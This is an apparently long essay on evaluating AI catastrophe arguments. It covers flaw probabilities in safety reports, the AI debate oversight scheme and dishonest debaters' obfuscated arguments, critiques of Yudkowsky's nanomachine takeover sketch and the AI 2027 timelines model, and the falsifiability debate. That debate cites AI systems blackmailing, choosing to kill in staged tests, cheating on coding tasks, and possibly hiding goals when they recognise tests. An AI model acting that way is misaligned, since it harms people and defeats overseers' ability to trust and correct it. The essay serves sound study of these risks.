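A safety report on a possible disaster gives only P(X|A), the probability of the disaster (X) if the report's own argument is sound (A). Suppose this is one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so we put the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster given a flaw also at one in a thousand. The probability that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the report's figure. Even if the report had concluded that disaster was impossible, the overall probability would still be one in a million.

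The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite research on biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw can be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Before anyone knew about radioactive heating, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old.

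A critic who refutes an AI scenario can apply the same formula. Suppose they gave the scenario a 10% chance, then found what looks like a proof that it can't happen. If there is a 5% chance that the proof is flawed, and a flaw would put them back at 10%, the probability is now 0.5%. Most people would call that a refutation. But to claim a probability of one in a million, the critic would have to be far more certain of the proof, with at most a 1 in 100,000 chance that it is flawed.

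Besides rechecking the same proof, the critic can look for a second, independent argument. If that argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the critic would return to a probability of 10% only if both arguments failed, the probability falls to 0.05%.

As Ord and colleagues point out, the formula makes little difference to moderate probabilities and lowers very high ones, so it doesn't favour the pessimists in general. If an argument puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.9% but has a 20% chance of being unsound, and the risk would be 10% if it were unsound, the overall probability is about 82%.

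The formula can also seem to prove too much, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. This doesn't help with AI, where the parties disagree about whether the proposed mechanisms are plausible. The formula shows that the risk isn't zero, but P(X|not A) still has to be estimated some other way.

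### The collider safety reviews

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collider could destroy the Earth by producing a black hole or a *strangelet*, a clump of unusual matter that might convert everything it touched into more of the same. Others feared that a collision might make the vacuum of space collapse into a lower-energy state.

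The main reply, the cosmic-ray argument, was that particles from space have been colliding with the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, often with more energy than a collider can produce, without destroying them. Like using conservation of energy to rule out perpetual motion machines, this argument doesn't depend on listing the ways a disaster could happen. If the natural collisions are similar enough to a collider's, it also covers dangers that no physicist has thought of. Advanced AI systems have no comparable natural record.

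Making the argument rigorous was much harder. A strangelet produced when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would be moving fast, while one produced in a head-on collision inside a collider could be slow, which would make it more likely to react with surrounding matter. Dar and colleagues addressed this in 1999 by considering collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would explode. They used the observed number of exploding stars to calculate a risk below two in a billion per year for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

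The safety case did contain an error. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. They corrected for this using estimates of how planets form, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The correction made the collider look even safer. Finding a flaw in a safety argument removes a reason to feel safe, but doesn't show that there is any danger.

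Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave three arguments that black holes produced by the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth, each covering the case in which the previous one fails. Several physical theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that got stuck inside the Earth or other bodies. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or black holes like them would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

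Giddings and Mangano published no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, and argues that such a number means little when the chance that the calculation is wrong is so much larger. Ord and colleagues calculated how small the risk would have to be to keep expected deaths below 1,000, with 6.5 billion people at risk. Even if the safety argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure, and that the safety report shouldn't be treated as final.

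### Flaws that nobody can locate

A critic may also be confident that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Researchers ran into this problem while studying *AI debate*, a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than we do. Two systems argue about a question, breaking their claims into smaller ones until a human judge can check one of them directly. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, in tests with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often produce a long argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called these *obfuscated arguments*.

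Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is known not to be prime, though nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, and therefore none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't say which without solving a problem too hard for any computer. The honest debater can give a different proof that the number isn't prime, but the dishonest one can reply that this proof must also contain a mistake somewhere.

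Barnes and Christiano were worried because they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, though they didn't think this particular trick would fool a judge. They had no solution to this problem. If an argument has a thousand steps and one flaw, a judge who checks twenty steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, the dishonest argument looks to the judge exactly like an honest one.

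Experts can often be justified in their confidence even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check. The forum post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI systems, whose short reasoning may become far too long to produce when broken into steps that people can judge. An engineer who says "this scenario would never work" may be relying on years of experience, and may be right even if they can't identify the faulty step. The scenario's author may also have good reasons for worrying that are hard to write down. Readers who have only the text can't tell which of them to trust.

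In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed rules under which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low and divides that one further. This repeats until a human judges the last claim. The prover scores points when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's errors.

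Suppose the prover presents ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Because the prover doesn't know where the flaw is, it can't gain much by challenging any of these estimates, so it no longer benefits from its own confusing argument.

The paper proves that an honest prover can expect to score at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, where d is the depth of the debate and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. This requires the prover to know the correct answers to all the smaller claims. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that if each smaller answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. The paper also proves a limit on dishonest provers, which holds even if the argument is unstable. For any prover, some estimator can hold the prover's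 average score to at most p/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small margin, where p is the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, as long as each claim divides into just a few smaller ones. Both results concern training over many questions and don't guarantee the right verdict in any one debate.

A faulty definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. Three of its authors found and corrected the error. Even when mathematicians are writing about hidden flaws in arguments, there is some chance that their own argument is unsound, which is the "not A" case in Ord and colleagues' formula.

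The stability condition makes the theorem hard to apply to risk scenarios. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of the studies support. Even if a sixth of all the studies were worthless, the majority would still favour the drug, so ρ is only 4 however many studies there are. A scenario in which all eight steps must hold has a ρ of 8, the worst possible value for eight claims, because one wrong step is enough to change the conclusion. The theorem also assumes that the debate ends with something a human can judge, and no judge today can check whether a future company will relax its controls.

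The estimator's strategy of spreading a little doubt over every claim also resembles what Yudkowsky criticizes as the multiple-stage fallacy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their rules reject an unstable argument even when its conclusion is true, since the rules can't distinguish it from a false one. The kind of mistake the judge may make therefore depends on who has to be the prover. The judge may dismiss a real danger if the prover is the author of a risk scenario, or hold back a harmless system if the prover is a company arguing that its AI system is safe.

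## What did it take to check two well-known scenarios?

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal has publicly checked two well-known accounts of AI catastrophe, one a few sentences long and the other accompanied by a computer model and several supporting documents. He has also written a scenario of his own, *Slopworld 2035*. The people he criticised replied both times, so we can see how much work each check took and how far it changed anyone's mind.

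### Diamondoid bacteria

Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* includes an illustration of how a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, could kill everyone. The AI's tiny machines build "diamondoid bacteria", which multiply using sunlight and elements from the air, ride the jet stream around the world, get into people's blood and "strike on a timer". This passage is 43 words long. In an earlier version, Yudkowsky explained where the machines would come from. The AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, has someone mix the proteins into a first crude machine, and uses each generation of machines to build a better one.

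titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, started with the phrase itself. He found no match for it in Google Scholar, and the earliest use he could find was a Twitter post from September 2021. He concluded that Yudkowsky had apparently coined it, perhaps to make nanobots more vivid, and he thought this unwise. Readers who search for the term and find nothing will assume that the author is making things up. The critic Émile Torres had already cited the phrase as a reason to dismiss AI risk, calling it "patently ridiculous".

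But there was real research behind the phrase, on a proposed technology called *diamondoid mechanosynthesis*. Chemists normally mix substances and let the molecules collide at random, whereas in mechanosynthesis a tool would push molecules together at precise positions. Eric Drexler, who first championed the idea, imagined microscopic factories, with belts and gears, that could build complex materials molecule by molecule and make copies of themselves. Diamondoids are hydrocarbons whose strong, cage-like structure made them a promising material for mechanosynthesis.

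In the early 2000s the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to turn the idea into a working factory. They expected to finish the first three of four stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

titotal skimmed their publications, which include about a dozen peer-reviewed articles, and explained one in detail. It examines a single operation, in which a tool carries two carbon atoms to a diamond surface, leaves them there and withdraws. Friction doesn't really exist between single atoms, so the tool can't grip its cargo. It has to form a chemical bond with the atoms and then break it. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick and then ripping it away.

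The paper's own simulations showed several problems. Two tools that met could fuse, or one could tear hydrogen atoms off the other, which would make it useless. When the tool withdrew, it tended to take the carbon atoms with it. A silicon version failed in every simulation and a germanium version in four out of five. A later paper claimed that a more advanced simulation showed the germanium tool working every time. titotal, who simulates matter at this scale for a living, found this unlikely but said he didn't know enough about how such simulations treat mechanical force to assess it.

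### Ten months on a diamond surface

Only one experimental team joined the project. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had become involved after criticising the idea in a debate. The project's website had little information about what happened next, so titotal emailed Moriarty.

Moriarty's team had spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few blurry images with an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. Without a clear image, nobody can tell whether an atom has ended up in the right place. On silicon, a researcher can restore a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the researcher has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. The team switched to silicon, where it used the tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended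 in the early 2010s, without placing any carbon atoms on a diamond surface.

titotal concluded that if Drexler's factories are possible, they probably won't consist of diamondoid. At the current rate of research, he guessed that they would take at least another 60 years, if they ever arrive. Moriarty also thought that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. Enthusiasts had been too optimistic before, including Yudkowsky himself, who guessed in 1999 that the technology would arrive by 2010. But titotal acknowledged that it is very hard to prove that a technology will never work if it doesn't break the laws of physics.

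The most useful evidence in this check came from an experiment that Moriarty's team had started in 2008 for other reasons. titotal could not have found the problem with the tip by reading Yudkowsky's essay more carefully, and he thought theorists would easily miss it. Critics of most AI scenarios have no such experiment to ask about.

titotal was less certain about the part of the question that matters most for AI risk, which is how much faster an AI system could do this research. He considered only the next decade or so and assumed no sudden explosion in AI abilities. He expected AI to speed up calculations and some laboratory work, but thought that preparing samples and finding out why an experiment failed would still take time.

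### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied the day the article appeared. He agreed that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce such machines in our lifetimes. But he thought titotal had missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. The two exchanged probability estimates.

| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
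|---|---|---|
| Could a self-copying factory made of diamondoid exist? | About 80% | Between 0 and 10% |
| Could something far better than ordinary life exist, in any material? | 95% | Above 95% for something better than bacteria, but he had no idea how much better |
| Would a million superintelligences build a powerful nanofactory within a few years? | About 50%, but only about 5% for one made of diamondoid | Probably not |

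Kokotajlo also thought that diamondoid bacteria in particular were unlikely. He and titotal disagreed about how fast a superintelligence could run experiments, a separate question that months of experiments on diamond can't settle. titotal argued that a laboratory with human staff works at human speed, and that an automated one would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo thought it might take less than a year if a whole nation was helping. He admitted that his 50% was a guess and said that titotal was guessing too.

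Yudkowsky's defenders also pointed out that he had offered the story only as a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find something better. That is a reasonable way to use an example, but the example is still open to criticism. If the technology turns out to be impossible, it can't serve as a lower bound, and Yudkowsky needs another example.

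One reader suggested that highly engineered bacteria would work just as well. Another said it would be too dangerous to explain exactly what kind. A third joked that he knew how to stop any engineered bacteria, but that his method was also too dangerous to reveal. A claim without details can't be checked, and both sides can use the same excuse for withholding them. Someone else suggested showing the details privately to a sceptic whom both sides trust.

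### The ship and the boilers

A commenter on titotal's article thought readers should worry less about AI when a proposed mechanism fails, and gave an analogy. Alice says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, an expert on steel and heat, shows that the boilers are fine. Alice then says the ship will sink anyway, because it will hit a sandbar. The commenter said she could still be right, but we should trust her prediction a little less.

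Others objected that Alice's real theory was sabotage, and that the boilers were only an example of what a saboteur might do. One of them replaced the saboteur with MacGyver, a television hero who can improvise his way out of anything. If this reader had put the chance of MacGyver sinking the ship at 56.4% before Bob's report, any change afterwards would be too small to measure.

The first commenter answered that if MacGyver's believers picked the ten clearest ways to sink the ship and all ten failed, everyone's confidence should fall. One failure should therefore lower it by some smaller amount.

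The first commenter is right about the direction. If proof that diamondoid bacteria could work would make someone more worried about AI, then evidence that they couldn't work must make that person less worried. How much less depends on how many other routes there are and on why the author chose this one. Someone who says the failure makes no difference is also saying that the example gave no support, in which case it shouldn't have persuaded anyone.

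titotal himself hadn't claimed to refute AI risk as a whole. When a reader complained that the article barely dealt with it, he answered that he had investigated one method that Yudkowsky had proposed.

### Yudkowsky's answer to his critics

Yudkowsky wrote in a November 2023 comment under the article that he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of a known way to build diamond structures. Covalent bonds are strong chemical bonds in which atoms share electrons.

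The new wording started another dispute. Yudkowsky had contrasted his imagined machines with proteins, which he described as folded up and held together by "static cling". The forum post *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* objected that living things are already full of covalent bonds. A protein is a long chain with a covalent backbone, and much weaker forces help keep it folded. The writer, who simulates crystals for a living, compared a protein to a large steel wire folded and fastened with welds, glue and bits of string. It would be misleading to say that string holds the wire together.

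Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to explain why flesh is weaker than diamond. The bonds in diamond have energies of hundreds of kilojoules per mole, while the forces that determine a protein's mechanical strength are about a hundred times weaker. In his view, tiny machines with diamond-like strength could rip apart human cells, and evolution has not produced them because it is bad at designing things like freely rotating wheels. He thought the extra detail about proteins added nothing to his explanation.

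In a comment on the same post, a protein engineer said the static cling line was obviously wrong as a statement of fact but a pretty good analogy. The critic agreed that diamond is stronger than protein, but pointed out that it is also stiffer and less versatile, and that enzymes work partly because they are flexible. The critic also offered Yudkowsky an accurate two-sentence version of his argument to use.

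By this point the discussion had led to a correction in a sentence about proteins. The critic still thought Drexler's machines wouldn't work in practice, and deferred that question.

### The timelines model behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) is a much longer scenario. It describes month by month how AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Whether the AI then kills everyone depends on government policy. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he and his co-authors wrote the scenario because they knew of no good ones that tried to play events all the way through.

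The story had five supporting documents. One of them, the timelines forecast, estimates when the leading AI company will have a *superhuman coder*, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story this happens in March 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

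The simpler of the forecast's two methods uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on software tasks and compares the results with how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. For example, a system with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take skilled people 15 minutes. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024.

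The model starts in 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland set the required horizon at ten years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. The model then allows for AI systems speeding up AI research, and adds a few months for the coder to become fast and cheap. It runs many times, drawing most of its numbers at random from ranges the forecasters chose.

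The date depends heavily on how the trend continues. In the *exponential* case, every doubling takes the same time, with a central estimate of 4.5 months. In the *superexponential* case, to which Lifland gave a 45% probability, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the time needed for n doublings is

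T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α.

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T/α. With the model's values, that limit is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, by which time the horizon has doubled infinitely many times.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, pointed out that the starting horizon doesn't appear in T/α, so it makes no difference to when the curve reaches infinity. A Reddit user had tried starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most common date for a superhuman coder was still in the middle of 2026, though the median was 2035. The calculation below leaves out the effect of AI on research speed and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

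| Starting horizon | Each doubling | Months to a horizon of 1.5 months | Months to a horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Always takes 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| 15 minutes | Takes 10% less time than the last | 29 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | Always takes 4.5 months | 206 | 234 |
| 15 nanoseconds | Takes 10% less time than the last | 44.6 | 44.8 |

Starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds delays the ten-year horizon by more than 13 years if doubling times are constant, but by only eight months if they shrink.

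The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a long reply giving its authors' views as of December 2025, argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Its reasoning is that how easy the next doubling is depends on how capable AI systems already are, so a system with a horizon of nanoseconds would be much further back on the same curve. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, which nobody had proposed as a forecast, but it makes the date depend even more on the other two numbers, the 4.5 months and the 10%.

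AI 2027's timelines forecast gave two arguments for expecting the length of tasks AI can do to double faster and faster. An AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. Long tasks also rely on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that can do thousand-year tasks may need little extra skill for two-thousand-year ones. titotal thought the second argument was weak, partly because AI systems learn from examples and far fewer examples exist of long tasks. The first argument doesn't show when the acceleration begins. The forecasters accepted that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though they didn't expect it to.

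titotal also drew six curves that could all be said to fit METR's data, if one accepts plausible reasons for ignoring some of the points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

### A bug, a graph and $500

The most important error concerned how much AI systems speed up AI research. titotal ran the model backwards and found that, in the model, progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up improvements in algorithms, which are one part of that progress, by only 3 to 30%.

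This was traced to a bug. In the model, AI research started at 1.1 times the speed it would have without AI and ended at 8.5 times. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. The bug had made research accelerate too early, and correcting it made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

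titotal found other problems as well.

- The more complex method, which the authors preferred, appeared to rely on a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. The code never used the curve. Each forecaster had entered a date by judgement.
- A graph that the authors shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model.
- One of the arguments for faster doublings, about companies releasing their systems sooner, pointed the wrong way if it was valid at all.

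The authors dropped that argument, apologised for the graph and clarified the description of the RE-Bench estimate. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each under a scheme that rewarded people for finding mistakes.

They rejected most of the rest. They defended adjusting a model by judgement when data are scarce, and said they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%. titotal had objected mainly to people basing life decisions on a "shoddy" model. The authors answered that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to make some assumption about when advanced AI will arrive, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, a forum response to the critique, took a similar position. It described titotal's technical investigation as phenomenal but his philosophical conclusions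 as overconfident.

### How much work the check took

titotal examined one of the five supporting documents, and his article was almost as long as the document he was criticising. He read about 300 lines of code, made around a dozen graphs and corresponded with the authors for weeks, all in his spare time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised the critique as high-effort and highly detailed.

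The critique needed checking too. titotal had said the write-up left out an important estimate, then found it in a table and apologised. Lifland had published an updated model shortly before the critique appeared. titotal thought most of his objections still applied, but he didn't have time to examine the new equations, most of which had no written explanation yet.

Judged by length alone, checking this document took about as much work as writing it, far less than the factor of ten in Brandolini's law. The published code made the job easier because titotal could run it backwards and find a wrong number, which nobody can do with a paragraph about diamondoid bacteria. But he didn't check the other four documents or the story itself, so a complete check would have taken far longer.

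### The revised forecast

In June 2025 Lifland said that the critique wasn't strong enough to move the authors' overall median significantly, but he soon added that it might be. By December the authors had calculated the combined effect of titotal's and Johnson's corrections and a few smaller ones of their own. In the simpler model with Lifland's numbers, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

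The AI Futures Project released a restructured model that December. It kept the superexponential curve, but its central estimate made each doubling only 8% easier than the last. The project had also raised its estimate of the current doubling time to between 5.5 and 6 months. By the simple formula, these values would move the point of infinity from 45 months to between 69 and 75. The comparison is rough because the new model measures progress by the computing power and quality of methods behind AI systems rather than by calendar time.

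Lifland remained very unsure about the shape of the curve. He tried estimating how much easier successive doublings become without first checking what his answers implied. They implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last for horizons between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier for horizons between weeks and years.

### What METR has measured since

METR's later measurements support fast growth. METR calculated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that 50% time horizons had doubled every 89 days, or about three months, since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). titotal had warned that the faster growth since 2024 might be temporary, but it has lasted so far.

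The authors' estimate, though, rose from 4.5 months to 5.5 or 6, and was back at 4 to 4.5 a year after publication. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of their reply noted that Kokotajlo had recently seen signs of a return to the old seven-month trend.

These figures don't yet show whether doublings are getting steadily faster, which was the main dispute. With the original values, the doubling time in the superexponential case would have fallen from 4.5 months to about 3.3 after a year, before counting any help from AI in research. Published estimates now range from about 3 to 4.5 months, which fits both curves.

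METR may also be unable to follow the trend much further with its current tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An early version of the AI system Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. In *AI 2027*, systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people years. To test that directly, METR would need tasks that long and a way to establish how long people take to do them.

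Even a very long horizon wouldn't prove that an AI system was a superhuman coder. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic tests, while much of the work at an AI company involves deciding what to do. The people METR timed were also not top experts and were new to the tasks, so comparing AI systems with experts on familiar work would give shorter horizons.

### A faulty derivation and a false conclusion

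titotal showed that parts of the timelines forecast were badly derived, but not that superhuman coders won't exist in 2027. A wrong method can still give the right answer, as when a child simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. He also declined to offer a forecast of his own.

In the comments on the critique, Ben West asked which better model he should use to make decisions. Gregory Lewis replied that titotal's point was about evidence, and that the work behind *AI 2027* shouldn't persuade anyone who didn't already find the scenario credible.

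Finding an error in a derivation can still be a good reason to change a probability. Someone who believed the 55% only because the model produced it should have lowered their estimate to about 30% once the model was corrected. Someone who had other reasons to expect fast progress, such as the opinions of researchers at AI companies, should have changed their estimate less.

Events in 2027 will not settle the argument about the model either. If a superhuman coder arrives in March, as forecast, the original model will still have contained a bug. If none has arrived by the end of the year, that will be consistent with the corrected model, which gives that outcome a probability of about 70%.

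## Can a story about future AI be tested against evidence?

The forecast behind *AI 2027* came with code that titotal could run, and the scenario has dates that readers can compare with events. Another well-known takeover story from 2025 offers much less to check. It appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to a review on Astral Codex Ten, the book first makes the basic case that AI is dangerous, then tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI, and finally argues that countries must act together to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

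The story of Sable illustrates how a superintelligence might defeat humanity. If no AI system ever does what Sable does, Yudkowsky and Soares can say they never predicted those events. Critics have therefore asked whether anyone can test the theory behind the story.

### The charge against the book

A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would count against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book fails this standard. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the book being wrong. Their essay begins by noting that critics think their work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares also have an interest in the outcome because they have staked their reputations on the danger.

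In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's training methods produce AI systems whose preferences are very different from ours, and that these systems will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want once they are more powerful than people. They compare training to evolution. Nobody could have predicted that evolution would produce creatures who enjoy ice cream, they say, and it is just as hard to predict what a trained AI system will want once it has power.

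Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about current training methods should predict something about the systems those methods have already produced. They say it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing superintelligence, but they call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable". They found almost no empirical research in the book's main chapter on this point. The chapter contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional company and its AI, Mink.

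The book's online supplement lists six kinds of evidence. They include AI systems that resorted to blackmail or chose to kill a person in staged tests, a system that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say that their theory of alien drives predicts this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six behaviours are distinctly human, so they fit a theory of human drives better.

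S.K.'s passage-by-passage reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, gives an example of an AI drive that is hard to describe as human. The chatbot GPT-4o developed an obsession with spirals and got users to post messages about it online. S.K. adds that human drives would be little comfort, since people with ordinary human drives have committed genocide.

Neither side defined "alien" or "human" behaviour before the cases occurred, so each can now fit the list to its own theory, and readers can only choose the description they prefer. A definition written down in 2023 could have made Grok's outburst count for one side and against the other.

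### What good behaviour shows

The critics' best evidence is that millions of people use AI systems every day, in situations that never appeared in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues say that this reasoning would justify suspecting anyone. In their example, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence.

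The cookie example works because we already know a great deal about colleagues, including that very few are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of powerful AI systems. S.K. instead objects that no current system could survive without people or take over the world, so a system that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying now.

Good behaviour in a test can be weak evidence that an AI system has no dangerous hidden goal. In an example with invented numbers, a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has such a goal. The system has a 90% chance of behaving well in a given test if it has the goal, and a 99% chance if it doesn't. A good result then lowers the reader's probability of a hidden goal only to about 48%, while a bad result raises it to about 91%. Twenty independent good results would lower it to about 13%. But the results are not independent if the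 system can recognise tests, because a system that hides its goal in one test will probably hide it in the others.

So S.K. is right that good behaviour from today's systems may be weak evidence. But as with the ship's boilers, the evidence has to be able to count against the book as well as for it. If good behaviour were no evidence at all, the supplement's six cases wouldn't support the book either.

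### Why the theory may be hard to test

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that decisive tests are scarce because engineers can test their safety methods only before AI systems are able to overpower us, while the methods have to work after that point, "on the first try". In their view, if the methods fail then, nobody will be left to learn from the result.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They note that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through similar intermediate stages, in which people can see problems and fix them. They point out that AI systems became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them and fixed the problems that appeared. The book's supplement answers that a slow rise wouldn't help much. It compares AI to dragons, which will roast anyone who tries to enslave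 them once they are fully grown, however long they take to grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that since there are no dragons, nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame.

Both sides could be partly right. However gradual the progress, some system will be the first that could win a fight with humanity, and nobody can rehearse that fight. But gradual progress would give engineers many similar, less dangerous problems to practise on. The two sides disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems will still work on stronger ones, and researchers can begin to study that before any system is strong enough to be dangerous.

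Defenders of the book also say that the charge applies equally to its critics. The view that AI systems will stay friendly as they become more powerful also predicts the chatbots we have now. If two theories make everything we see before a takeover equally likely, no observation before then can favour either. Readers can then rely only on their initial probabilities and their judgement of the arguments.

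This reply works when the theories make the same predictions, but some claims can be proved and never disproved, such as the claim that unicorns exist. A single attempt would prove the claim that an AI system will someday try to take over, but no amount of waiting would disprove it. Adding a date removes this difference, because both the prediction that an AI system will try by 2040 and the prediction that none will can turn out wrong. Besides predicting that nothing bad will happen, Barnett and colleagues expect repeated releases and repairs to keep making AI systems safer. That expectation would be wrong if control got worse from one generation to the next.

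A claim that is hard to test can still be true. In the comments on the forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader wrote that when a risk follows logically from what we know, it is silly to answer that there is no empirical evidence. That would be a fair reply if everyone accepted the premises. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the book argues at length for three premises, including that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, but barely argues for two equally important ones. A review in Lawfare finds the central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI systems the right goals, whether a system with the wrong ones would actually defeat us, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. These gaps make it hard to justify a title that says everyone dies, though the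 thesis could still be true.

Some people who expect catastrophe argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the events leading up to it. For example, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the probability that it lasts an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Physicists are confident of this because the same law predicts that half of a large sample will decay in the first minute, and measurements confirm it. Similarly, an astronomer who predicts an asteroid impact can say where the asteroid will appear in the sky next month. The theory of alien drives would be more convincing if it also made predictions that could be checked before the outcome.

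### A fair test

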